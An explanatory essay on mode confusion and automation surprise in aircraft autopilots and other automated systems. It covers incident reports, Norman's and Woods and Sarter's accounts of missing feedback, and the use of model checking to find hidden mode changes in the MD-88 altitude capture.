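# Automation surprises and mode confusion: what happens when automated systems change behaviour without telling the operator

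## What a mode is and how a system changes mode by itself

Mode confusion and automation surprise are terms from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. They describe what happens when an automated system does one thing while the person in charge of it believes it is doing another. Most of the research concerns airline pilots, partly because such mistakes have contributed to fatal crashes. The same problem occurs in cars, on ships and in hospitals, and more recently with AI systems that carry out tasks for users.

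A mode is a setting that determines how a system behaves and how it interprets the operator's inputs. The operator is whoever directs or supervises the system, whether a pilot, a nurse or someone watching television. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a "universal" remote control with one button each for the television, the video recorder, the stereo and the cable box. A viewer presses the video button, starts a film, hears the telephone ring and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still in video mode. The viewer has made a mode error, an action that is right for the mode the operator believes is active but wrong for the actual mode. The remote has no display, and its buttons look the same whichever one the viewer pressed last, so the viewer has to remember which mode it is in.

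Unlike a remote control, a car's cruise control can change mode without anyone pressing a button, as Degani found on a rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 mph, and he set the cruise control to that speed. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 mph for some ten miles. The pedal overrode the cruise control without switching it off, and nothing in the car showed that it was still engaged. At his exit he lifted his foot, meaning to coast down the ramp and take the curve at the end slowly. Just below 40 mph the cruise control took over again, and the car surged into the intersection, which was luckily empty. In Andre and Degani's analysis of this cruise control, the return from manual override to automatic speed control is the only change of state that doesn't require the driver to press or slide something. It happens by itself when the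 car slows to the stored speed.

For most of those ten miles Degani was in a state of mode confusion, which means holding a false belief about which mode is active or what it will do. Letting the car coast was the mode error. The jolt was the automation surprise, which occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. Mode confusion can last a long time without consequences, and often only the surprise ends it. Anjali Joshi, Steven Miller and Mats Heimdahl described two forms of mode confusion in a 2003 paper quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). The crew may believe that the system is in a different mode, or may know the mode but misunderstand its behaviour. A driver who remembered setting the cruise control, but thought that the gas pedal cancelled it, would be confused in the second way.

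The car had no annunciation, which is any signal that indicates a system's current mode or a change of mode to the operator. Airliners have many annunciations.

### The automation on an airliner

Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the two-axis autopilot common on smaller aircraft, which controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank of the wings) to hold a heading and an altitude or to follow a programmed course. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust. The flight management computer stores the route and speeds that the crew have entered, combines them with navigation and performance data, and supplies targets for the autopilot and the autothrottle.

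Pilots can have the aircraft follow the computer's plan, or they can set a speed, heading or altitude themselves using the knobs and buttons on the mode control panel. Each of these is a different mode. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a 2004 count by Boeing researchers that Rosenkrans cites. Several are active at once because thrust, roll and pitch each have their own modes.

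Pilots read the modes on the flight mode annunciator (FMA), a strip of short text labels at the top of each pilot's main display. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's incident report *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUR, near Renmark, South Australia* (2015) describes the layout for that aircraft. From left to right, the labels name the autothrottle mode, the roll mode and the pitch mode. Engaged modes, which are currently in control, appear in green. Armed modes, which will engage once some condition is met, appear beneath them in smaller white letters. In a climb, "N1" in the left column means that the autothrottle is keeping the engines at a set limit of rotation speed, and "VNAV SPD" in the right column means that the autopilot is adjusting pitch to keep the speed in the computer's plan. A Flight Safety Foundation briefing note lists failure to check the armed or selected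 mode on the FMA among the errors that can put an aircraft on the wrong flight path.

### Three ways for a mode to change

The simplest mode change is a direct one, in which the operator selects the new mode, for example by pressing a button. Even a direct change can cause confusion. Rosenkrans reprints a February 2007 report from the captain of a Boeing 757, whose first officer set 6,100 ft on the panel and chose the "flight level change" mode for the descent. That mode gave no protection for the altitude restrictions on the approach. When the captain called for a pull-up, the aircraft was at about 9,400 ft, just short of a point that it had to cross at 10,000 ft or higher. Pilots can also change the mode by accident. In another report from the same month, a DC-9 first officer cleaned the panel with a wet wipe in cruise at 34,000 ft and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into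 a climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb until an alert came on at 34,250 ft.

A mode can also change because the aircraft has reached a target. When a Boeing 737 reaches the cruise altitude its pilots programmed, the pitch mode changes from VNAV SPD to VNAV PTH ("path"), which holds the altitude. At the same moment, the autothrottle switches from holding a thrust limit to holding a speed. Both changes happen without the pilots touching anything. In a sense, the pilots asked for them when they entered the altitude, but that may have been an hour earlier.

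Lastly, a system's own protective or internal logic can change the mode, even when the operator has set no target that would trigger the change. On the 737, if speed falls to a certain minimum in a climb, the autopilot may under some conditions lower the nose, climbing more slowly to preserve speed. Other changes are harder to foresee. In another report from Rosenkrans's selection, dated December 2007, the captain of a 737-700 said his aircraft was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The roll mode changed from "heading select", which turns the aircraft to the chosen heading and stops the turn there, to "control wheel steering", in which the autopilot responds to pressure on the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft continued past its heading. It was about 70 degrees off course by the time air traffic control intervened.

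A mode change is indirect when the system makes it based on its own logic, its sensors or its interpretation of some other input, without a direct command from the operator (Woods and Sarter, 1998, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*). Changes on reaching a target and changes from internal logic are both indirect, and the line between them is not sharp. Cruise control that re-engages at 40 mph has reached a target, but if the driver has forgotten that target, the change is hard to tell apart from one the system made on its own.

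### A climb out of Adelaide

What happened on a Virgin Australia flight is a harmless example of an indirect change, with unusually good figures. The Boeing 737-800 left Adelaide for Brisbane at about 6 am on 7 November 2014. According to the ATSB report, it climbed normally at 280 knots in VNAV, the mode that follows the computer's vertical plan. At about 25,000 ft the captain switched to "level change", in which the autopilot keeps the speed shown on the mode control panel. He later recalled that turbulence may have been the reason. The crew meant to go back to VNAV but forgot.

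At about 26,500 ft the autopilot switched, as designed, from holding 280 knots to holding Mach 0.69, the equivalent Mach number at that moment. Mach number is the ratio of an aircraft's true speed to the speed of sound. Climbing jets normally make this switch because a fixed indicated airspeed becomes a higher Mach number as the air thins. In a standard atmosphere, 280 knots at the planned cruise altitude of 39,000 ft would be about Mach 0.89, above this type's limit of 0.82.

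Holding the Mach number has the opposite effect on the airspeed indicator. The instrument works from the pressure of the oncoming air, known as dynamic pressure, and thin air exerts less of it. If *q* is the dynamic pressure, *p* the pressure of the surrounding air and *M* the Mach number, then

*q* = 0.7 × *p* × *M*²

With *M* fixed, *q* is proportional to *p*. Indicated airspeed varies roughly with the square root of *q*. Standard air pressure is about 34.7% of its sea-level value at 26,500 ft and 19.4% at 39,000 ft, so climbing from the lower height to the higher one should multiply indicated airspeed by √(0.194/0.347), or about 0.75, reducing it from 280 knots to about 209. The exact formula, which accounts for air compression, gives 211.

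The recorded data agree closely. The airspeed fell by about eight knots a minute for roughly eight minutes, and neither pilot noticed. A magenta marker on the airspeed scale showed the selected speed, but that was now a Mach number, so the marker moved down the scale with the airspeed. The FMA label for a level-change climb, "MCP SPD", shows that the speed target comes from the mode control panel, but not whether it is in knots or Mach.

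The captain noticed the falling speed only as the aircraft was levelling off at 39,000 ft. The speed marker had reached the top of an amber bar, which shows the minimum speed for normal manoeuvring, at about 216 knots. Below that speed at that height, an aircraft no longer has the full margin for turning before the buffeting that precedes a stall. A "buffet alert" message had also appeared on the flight management computer's data-entry screen. The captain selected Mach 0.77, the speed reached a low of about 211 knots, and the crew re-engaged VNAV as the aircraft accelerated. Stronger warnings, including a spoken "airspeed low" alert and a device that shakes the control column, did not activate. The crew mentioned low sun through the windscreen, radio and cabin calls, and breakfast, which the two pilots had eaten in turn during the climb.

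| | What the crew intended (VNAV) | What happened (level change) |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed held at first | 280 knots | 280 knots |
| Change to constant Mach | about 32,000 ft | about 26,500 ft |
| Mach number then held | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Indicated airspeed at 39,000 ft | about 240 knots | about 211 knots at the lowest |

An automatic change from knots to Mach would therefore have happened in either mode, but at a different height and with a different number. The named mode remained level change throughout, although the autopilot was now holding something different. This still counts as a mode change by the definition used here, because the system behaved differently afterwards.

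ATSB's *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUZ, near Launceston, Tasmania* describes a similar event in January 2013, when another 737-800 crew selected level change at 250 knots and also forgot to return to VNAV.

### Where the terms come from

The term "mode error" comes from word processing. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 everyday blunders, 200 of them from his own collection, to work out how people come to do things they did not intend. He named the error after a problem with text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. Norman also listed aircraft autopilots and digital watches among the devices at risk. His category was wider than the later one and included cases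 with no machine mode, such as a man who picked up a ringing telephone and shouted "Come in". For Norman, the person carries out the action properly but misjudges the situation. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, places the problem partly in the machine, because a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes.

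Norman's editors changed mode when the user typed something. Cockpit automation sometimes changed mode without any such input, and pilots' complaints reflected this. Woods and Sarter list these complaints, extending a list from a 1989 study in which Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, asked airline pilots about their new computerised aircraft. The list begins with "What is it doing now?" and soon reaches "How did I get into this mode?" For the term "automation surprise", they cite *Automation surprises*, a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). Andre and Degani wrote in the same year that the term was in common use but ill-defined. Woods and Sarter do link it to something observable. In most of the cases they studied, crews discovered their mistake from the movement of the aircraft and not from the displays, for instance when it flew past the point where it should have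 begun to descend.

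## Why operators miss unannounced changes

According to Woods and Sarter, automation surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together. The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and the operator's mental model has gaps. A mental model is a person's working idea of how the system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Woods and Sarter drew on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulated flights.

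The 737-700 that turned past its heading after hitting a wake shows how the conditions can combine. Pilots normally check whether a button press worked, but neither pilot had asked for a new roll mode, so neither had that reason to look. A pilot who knew that the autopilot could drop into control wheel steering after such an upset might have checked anyway. A pilot who didn't know this had only a short label on the flight mode annunciator (FMA) to show the change.

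Pilots have gaps in their mental models partly because of how airlines train them. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of "basic" modes and left pilots to learn the others on the job. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic. They were also shortening courses under economic pressure, even though the automation gave pilots more to learn.

### Discovering the change from the aircraft

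Crews usually notice the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, so they can't start working out the cause until the flight path or speed has gone wrong by enough for someone to see or feel it. The crew climbing out of Adelaide had time to recover despite this delay, because their speed fell slowly and they were far above the ground. An aircraft 1,000 ft above the ground and descending at 1,500 ft a minute would reach the ground in 40 seconds, so a crew that took 20 seconds to notice the descent would lose half the time available for recovery.

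The remaining time is also the busiest. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle" in which the people in charge have to monitor, communicate and think more as trouble in the process grows. An obscure display therefore does the most harm when they have the least attention to spare. Some pilots used up time trying to make the automation work when they could have flown the aircraft more directly. When asked why they had not switched it off, they said it wasn't doing what they had programmed, so they had tried to get it to do that.

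Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. In the usual design, the operator spends most of the day watching normal conditions but is responsible for stepping in when something unusual happens.

### Available data and observable data

The display often shows the correct mode throughout such an event. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the availability of data from observability. Data are available if they are merely present somewhere in some form, while observability concerns the mental work needed to get meaning out of them. For Woods and Sarter, a good display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

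The FMA does badly by this test. To notice a mode change on it, a pilot must look at the right time, remember the previous label, and work out what the new one implies for the flight path. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it". The moving map, which shows the route and the aircraft's position on it, takes much less work. A pilot can see at a glance that the aircraft is heading away from the route, even without suspecting a problem beforehand.

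Woods and Sarter wanted something similar for vertical navigation, although they conceded it would be much harder to design. They also wanted displays to emphasise mode changes and what the automation would do next, because the existing labels mostly showed the current configuration. They didn't expect minor adjustments to those labels to help much.

### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) thought the fault in accidents with automated systems lay in the lack of continual feedback to the people in charge. Some critics in the 1980s instead blamed "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over too much of the work, but accident rates had been falling as automation spread.

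He asked readers to compare a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. To the captain, the two cases are alike, because something else is now flying the aircraft. If a fault makes the aircraft pull gradually to one side, the autopilot corrects for it and the crew find out only by chance. The first officer would also correct for it, but would probably remark on having to correct more and more and wonder aloud why. Even if the first officer has no idea of the cause, the remark is useful because it prompts the others to look for it.

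Norman took a real example from a report that a captain filed in 1987 with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Shortly after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 ft, the second officer, who looked after the aircraft's systems, mentioned that he was feeding all the engines from tank 2 but the level in tank 3 was falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the two sides were by then about 2,000 lb out of balance. The autopilot had been holding the wings level, and the turned wheel was the only sign that it was doing so. All three men could have seen the wheel, but the second officer's puzzled comment led to the discovery.

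Norman's comparison assumes a co-pilot who speaks up, and people do not always do so. He described a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 with no automation involved. The first officer made nearly all the required calls, including one that the approach was too low, and got no reply. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead, but his silence seemed normal because he was president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and rarely answered calls. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. For Norman, such cases confirmed that missing feedback is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying.

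Norman argued that designers leave out feedback because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer whose task is to hold the wings level has finished when they stay level, so information for the crew looks like an extra. He also thought that poor feedback damages people's understanding over time, since they build their mental models from what the system shows them. If he is right, two of Woods and Sarter's conditions are linked, because weak feedback helps create the gaps in the operator's knowledge.

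### Silent compensation and the abrupt handover

The autopilot in the fuel-leak case corrected for a growing problem without showing that it was doing so (silent compensation). An autopilot did the same in 1985 on a China Airlines 747 that lost power in one engine and ended up in a dive.

A simplified model shows why this is hard to detect. Let a fault push the aircraft into a roll with a strength *d* that grows steadily from zero at a rate *r*, so that after a time *t*

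*d* = *r* × *t*

Suppose a fault grows at a constant rate *r* from *t* = 0, and let *U* be the largest correction the autopilot can apply. The autopilot matches the fault exactly and keeps the wings level until *t* = *U*/*r*. A pilot who watches only the aircraft's attitude sees nothing wrong during that time, although the autopilot has used half of its available correction by the halfway point. If the autopilot disconnects at the limit, the pilot must suddenly counter the full force *U* while working out what caused it.

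Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control". They give ice on the wings and engine trouble as typical causes, both of which can make lift uneven. The crew may take over too late, or without being ready for the disturbance.

In this model, an alarm based on the aircraft's deviation stays off until the autopilot has run out of correction, so a warning should be based on how hard the autopilot is working. But a single threshold is a crude way to report that. Woods and Sarter say that designers often set such thresholds too early or too late, and that a sound for every movement of the trim, which adjusts the aircraft's balance, would tell pilots too much. They favour feedback that strengthens in stages as the automation nears its limits. Norman thought that any competent programmer could write a monitor for one known fault, such as a fuel imbalance. But in 1989 nobody knew how to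 build a system that would recognise an unfamiliar problem and report it without becoming a nuisance.

### Human and machine as a team

Norman's talkative co-pilot belongs to a crew with habits of working together, which Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) describe in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. People who work together enter into a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate and prevent misunderstandings. They need to be able to predict and redirect one another. They also need common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share about the task, and they have to repair it when it fails. Anyone who means to drop out must signal this to the others.

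In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues illustrate the duty to signal with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, so he follows Alice, who does. If they have agreed on this, Alice drives more slowly and avoids complicated short cuts, and neither turns off without telling the other. If they haven't agreed properly, Bob may see her taking side streets, decide she is lost and go his own way, while she circles back to look for him.

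Their analysis also helps explain why an operator may not think to check. When people share a plan and would normally speak up about a change, they take silence as a sign that nothing has changed. A pilot who hears and sees nothing unusual from the autopilot may therefore infer that it is still flying the selected heading. That inference is reasonable with a good human colleague, but it fails with a machine that can stop following the heading without a noticeable signal.

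Operators can miss a change even when the system signals it. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues use the psychologist Herbert Clark's "ladder" of four steps, in which the receiver has to attend to a message, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. A mode label can fail at any of these steps. The pilot may be looking elsewhere, may glance at the label without taking it in, or may read it correctly without knowing what the mode does. At an army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, someone had entered a critical event on a large shared display. The brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff because he could not tell whether the man had seen it.

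Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the design requirements to observability and directability. Observability means users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability means they can redirect it easily. A pilot who spots a wrong mode but can only accept it or fly manually has observability but little directability.

The comparison with a team has limits. Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote that no automation then existing or on the horizon could fully enter into the compacts that people make. They also saw a conflict in their own requirements, since a system that adapts to the operator may become harder to predict. Signals take time and attention, so a machine that reported everything would also be a poor teammate. The account is more useful as a description of what operators need than as proof that meeting those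 needs will prevent accidents.

### Misuse, training and complacency

Manufacturers had a different explanation. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 presentation by La Burthe of Airbus, who said that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft". Other designers told them that the equipment had performed as designed, or that some people had trouble with modern technology. This view has some merit, since the equipment often does work as specified and most crews fly the same aircraft safely. Designers also have to keep new cockpits compatible with older ones, control costs and provide the functions that airlines ask for. La Burthe also complained about human factors specialists who opposed automation as such, and Norman, Woods and Sarter would have agreed with him about that.

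Showing that an aircraft was flyable does not prove that the pilot caused the accident. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how military accident investigators made this inference in the 1940s. They blamed the pilot because the aircraft would fly, other pilots had flown it successfully and the cockpit contained the necessary data. But they had established only that the data were available, not how pilots used the cockpit. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied that use, and in 1947 showed that the instruments and controls led pilots into systematic mistakes. Woods and Sarter argued that a failure always has several contributors, each necessary and none sufficient alone, and they did not want to transfer the blame to designers or managers.

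Another response is to keep the equipment and give pilots more training or stricter rules about checking and calling out each mode change. Woods and Sarter also wanted more training, especially practice in unusual situations, but they said that telling pilots to look harder was generally ineffective when conditions are changing. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the turned control wheel, despite having read the original report. This is weak evidence for their view, because it was one run and the wheel is a subtler cue than a mode label. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group of industry and government bodies, reached a similar judgement from broader evidence. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) quotes its conclusion that training could improve but had not been able to remove these errors completely.

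Psychologists have also proposed that operators trust reliable automation too much and stop checking it. In a model by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, this complacency biases operators' attention and leads them to lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on. Norman later took up the idea in writing about self-driving cars, warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors learn to be complacent.

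Critics object that such labels can be circular. An investigator sees that a pilot missed a mode change, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then cites complacency as the cause. "Loss of situation awareness" is circular in the same way if the only evidence for it is that the pilot did not know something the investigator now knows. *Human factors and folk models*, a 2004 article, uses complacency as its main example of an explanation that replaces one label with another, cannot be falsified, and is applied to situations it was never meant to cover. The objection is strongest against accident reports written in hindsight. It is weaker if researchers decide beforehand how often a careful operator should check a display, and then measure whether people fall short. Parasuraman and Manzey's model assumes that such a standard exists.

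### Observations that would separate the explanations

*Models of Automation Surprise* used answers from a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands to compare the complacency model with one by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large. By its reading, the complacency model predicted that a surprise would sharply reduce trust, that an alarm or a colleague would usually reveal the surprise, and that pilots would blame excessive trust or lost awareness. The other model predicted that trust would change little, that pilots would discover the surprise themselves, and that lack of knowledge would be the main cause.

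Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and 89% of those who answered the next question had noticed the problem themselves. The article concluded that the data fitted the second model on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which made them more likely to recall surprises they had discovered on their own.

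The figures on causes are also hard to compare, because the percentages may not all have the same base. Pilots most often cited a system malfunction, in 63% of the events. The article interpreted this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable. It reported lack of knowledge at 19% and excessive trust at 12%, but the 12% is a share of all 315 reasons given. The 38 mentions of excessive trust equal 21% of the 180 events. If the 19% is a share of events, as the 63% is, pilots named excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

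Better evidence would come from recording where pilots look during a mode change, what they notice and what they expect to happen next, because the explanations predict different results on these measures.

| Proposed main cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system acts without an instruction | Pilots miss more indirect changes than commanded ones, with the same labels on display |
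| Gaps in the mental model | Pilots read the new label correctly but predict the wrong behaviour |
| Weak feedback | Pilots with the same training notice far more changes when the display is different |
| Poor monitoring or complacency | Pilots who miss changes have checked less often than a standard fixed in advance, and those who meet it catch them |

When a pilot looks straight at a changed label and still doesn't notice it, the miss is hard to explain by poor monitoring discipline, because the pilot was monitoring. If misuse were the cause, misses should cluster among particular crews or airlines. If most crews miss the same change in the same circumstances, the cause is probably something they have in common. It could be the display, or a gap in a training course they all took.

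## Finding mode confusion on paper: models of the machine and of the user

If a flaw in the display or the training course makes most crews miss the same mode change, an analyst should be able to find that flaw by studying the design, without watching any crew. In the late 1990s several researchers developed ways to do this, some as part of a NASA initiative described in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999). In one version, the analyst writes down, in the same form, how the machine changes state and what the user believes about it, then checks whether the two can ever disagree.

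### Running two models on the same events

Both descriptions are finite state machines. A finite state machine is a list of states and a list of rules, each giving the next state when a certain event happens. For an autopilot, the events include the pilot's inputs and things that happen in flight, such as reaching an altitude.

The user's version is normally simpler than the real one, and this needn't cause trouble. A driver can think of an automatic gearbox as having a single "drive" state, although it has several gears, because the pedals work the same way in all of them. The analyst therefore has to specify which facts the user must get right. Let *s* be the state of the machine and *u* the state of the user model. Let *f*(*s*) be the fact that matters, such as whether the aircraft will level off, and *g*(*u*) the user's expectation about it. The requirement is that

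*f*(*s*) = *g*(*u*)

for every pair (*s*, *u*) that the two models can reach together.

To test this, a computer program starts from the initial pair and applies every possible event to both models. It adds any new pairs to a list and repeats the process for each of them. Because the number of states is finite, the search must end, either because it reaches a pair that breaks the requirement or because there are no new pairs left. If it finds a bad pair, the events that led there show how an automation surprise can happen. Computer scientists loosely call this kind of exhaustive search model checking, and hardware designers routinely use it on systems with tens of millions of states.

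Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, compared model checking with simulator trials. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than a simple model does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby noted that in hardware design, searching a simplified model completely generally finds more problems than testing the real thing partially. He still wanted to keep the simulator trials.

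The method can reveal a user model that predicts the wrong mode or behaviour, which training may correct. It can also reveal a display that looks the same in two states that behave differently, a defect that training can't correct. Degani's cruise control had this defect. Andre and Degani point out that its switches looked the same whether the system was on with no speed set or engaged but overridden with the gas pedal. Even a driver who understood the system completely would have to remember the earlier button presses to know whether it would take over again as the car slowed.

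### The altitude capture on the MD-88

Rushby's main example is one of five altitude deviations that occurred in a NASA study, in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described it in a 1995 paper.

The autopilot in the example has four pitch modes:

- VERT SPD climbs at the rate the pilot has set.
- IAS holds the airspeed the pilot has set, at whatever rate of climb that allows.
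- ALT CAP flies a smooth curve to level off at the selected altitude.
- ALT HLD holds the current altitude.

Separately, the altitude capture can be armed, so that the aircraft climbs only as far as the selected altitude. If it isn't armed, a climb in VERT SPD or IAS continues without limit. As the aircraft nears the selected altitude with the capture armed, the autopilot switches itself to ALT CAP and disarms the capture. This does no harm as long as the autopilot stays in ALT CAP, because that mode is already levelling the aircraft off.

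The crew had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 ft when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 ft. The captain selected 5,000 ft, which armed the altitude capture, and chose VERT SPD at about 2,000 ft a minute. Passing 4,000 ft, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot changed to ALT CAP, and the label "ALT" disappeared from the armed modes on the FMA. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 ft a minute. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of the episode, reports that he wanted a less abrupt level-off.

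Turning the wheel returned the autopilot to VERT SPD, but the capture was no longer armed, so the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the ALT HLD button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 ft while the altitude warning sounded repeatedly.

His explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. But it was natural for someone with the user model that Rushby assumed. In that model, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, the capture determines whether it stops climbing, and an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it.

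*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) draws this user model with three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. Its diagram of the autopilot has four states, because the user model's "capture active" covers both an armed capture and ALT CAP. Merging the two would be harmless if every input had the same effect in both, but selecting VERT SPD or IAS leaves an armed capture in place, whereas in ALT CAP it cancels the levelling-off.

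| Event | Pitch mode afterwards | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot level off? | What the user model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain selects 5,000 ft and VERT SPD | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captain presses IAS | IAS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | VERT SPD | No | **No** | **Yes** |

Rushby wrote both models for Murphi, a search program from Stanford University. He required that the user expect a capture exactly when the capture was armed or the pitch mode was ALT CAP. Murphi found a sequence that violated this requirement in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects VERT SPD. Palmer published his own Murphi analysis, *Murphi busts an altitude* (1999).

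Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Palmer had already found the problem by hand in 1997. Leveson's group kept a list of about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors, including indirect mode changes. She and Palmer searched a formal description of the autopilot for such changes and found the switch to ALT CAP. Their check needs no user model, but it flags every indirect change, even those that would not mislead anyone.

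### Removing the hidden step or announcing it

Leveson and Palmer proposed keeping the automatic switch to ALT CAP but removing its side effect, so that the capture would stay armed until the autopilot entered ALT HLD. A pilot who turned the wheel during ALT CAP would then change only how the aircraft climbed to its altitude.

When Rushby made this repair in his model and ran the search again, he found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed ALT HLD partway through a climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, while the user model still had the capture armed. Leveson and Palmer's specification had the same flaw. They hadn't reported it, though they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals for the autopilot.

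Rushby changed the design so that ALT HLD only suspended the capture, but the search found another problem. Pressing the capture button a second time during ALT CAP disarmed the capture, but the aircraft went on levelling off. He then made the autopilot ignore that button in ALT CAP, and Murphi found no disagreement between the two models. Of the 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations of pitch mode, real capture and believed capture, only seven could occur in the final design.

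Leveson and Palmer pointed out that even with this repair, the autopilot could "ping-pong" between pitch modes. If the pilot selects VERT SPD close to the target altitude with the capture still armed, the autopilot may go straight back to ALT CAP. They suggested that the switching rule might need a margin to prevent this.

The alternative is to leave the disarming in place and announce it. Rushby modelled a light that is on whenever the capture is armed, and a forgetful pilot whose belief about the capture can flip at any moment but who corrects it by looking at the light before each input. After each input, this pilot always knew whether the aircraft would capture. Rushby tested the light only on the repaired design, but checking it before each input would also prevent the captain's mistake in the original one. There, the light would go out as the autopilot entered ALT CAP, and a pilot who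 looked at it before turning the wheel would know that nothing was going to stop the climb.

The simulated cockpit already had much the same signal, since "ALT" disappeared from the FMA when the capture disarmed. But in the outline of the episode, the pilot looks at the FMA and then reaches for the wheel, and the mode changes during the reach. The captain had a tenth of a second to notice the change. In Rushby's model, the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, so the mode can't change in between. Removing the side effect is the better repair for this sequence because it works no matter when the pilot looks. An announcement could still have helped afterwards. At 4,000 ft a minute, the aircraft needed a little under 15 seconds to reach 5,000 ft, which was long enough for the captain to press a button if alerted to the problem.

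### When no user model is good enough

In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann set out what a user needs to operate a machine reliably, taking the machine's behaviour and the user's tasks as given. The user model must include every condition that affects whether the task succeeds, and the interface must show whether each condition currently holds. Both can omit anything that doesn't affect the task.

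They illustrated this with an abstract machine in which one input leads to the same final state by either of two routes. One route might involve something dangerous, such as deploying the thrust reversers in flight. A hidden condition decides which route the machine takes. Users can predict the route only if they know what the condition does and can see whether it holds. Another condition decides only whether the machine makes a harmless detour, so users don't need to know about it.

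Degani and Heymann then examined an autopilot in airline service that failed on both counts. Like the MD-88's, it enters a capture mode by itself as the aircraft approaches the selected altitude. The height at which capture begins varies with the rate of climb, among other things. If the pilot selects a different altitude after capture begins, the result depends on whether the new altitude is above or below that height.

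Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, compared a model of this autopilot with two possible user models. The first was a rule of thumb that pilots might form from common cases: in capture mode, the aircraft always goes to the selected altitude. The second followed the training manual, which indicated that selecting a new altitude returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode. In that mode, the aircraft levels off only if the selected altitude lies ahead of it. In his example, an aircraft climbing to 27,000 ft enters capture mode at 25,000 ft, and the pilot selects a new altitude as it passes 26,000 ft.

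| New altitude | What the aircraft does | Rule of thumb predicts | Training manual predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,500 ft | Climbs and levels off | Climbs and levels off | Climbs and levels off |
| 25,500 ft | Descends and levels off | Descends and levels off | **Climbs without limit** |
| 24,500 ft | Climbs without limit | **Descends and levels off** | Climbs without limit |

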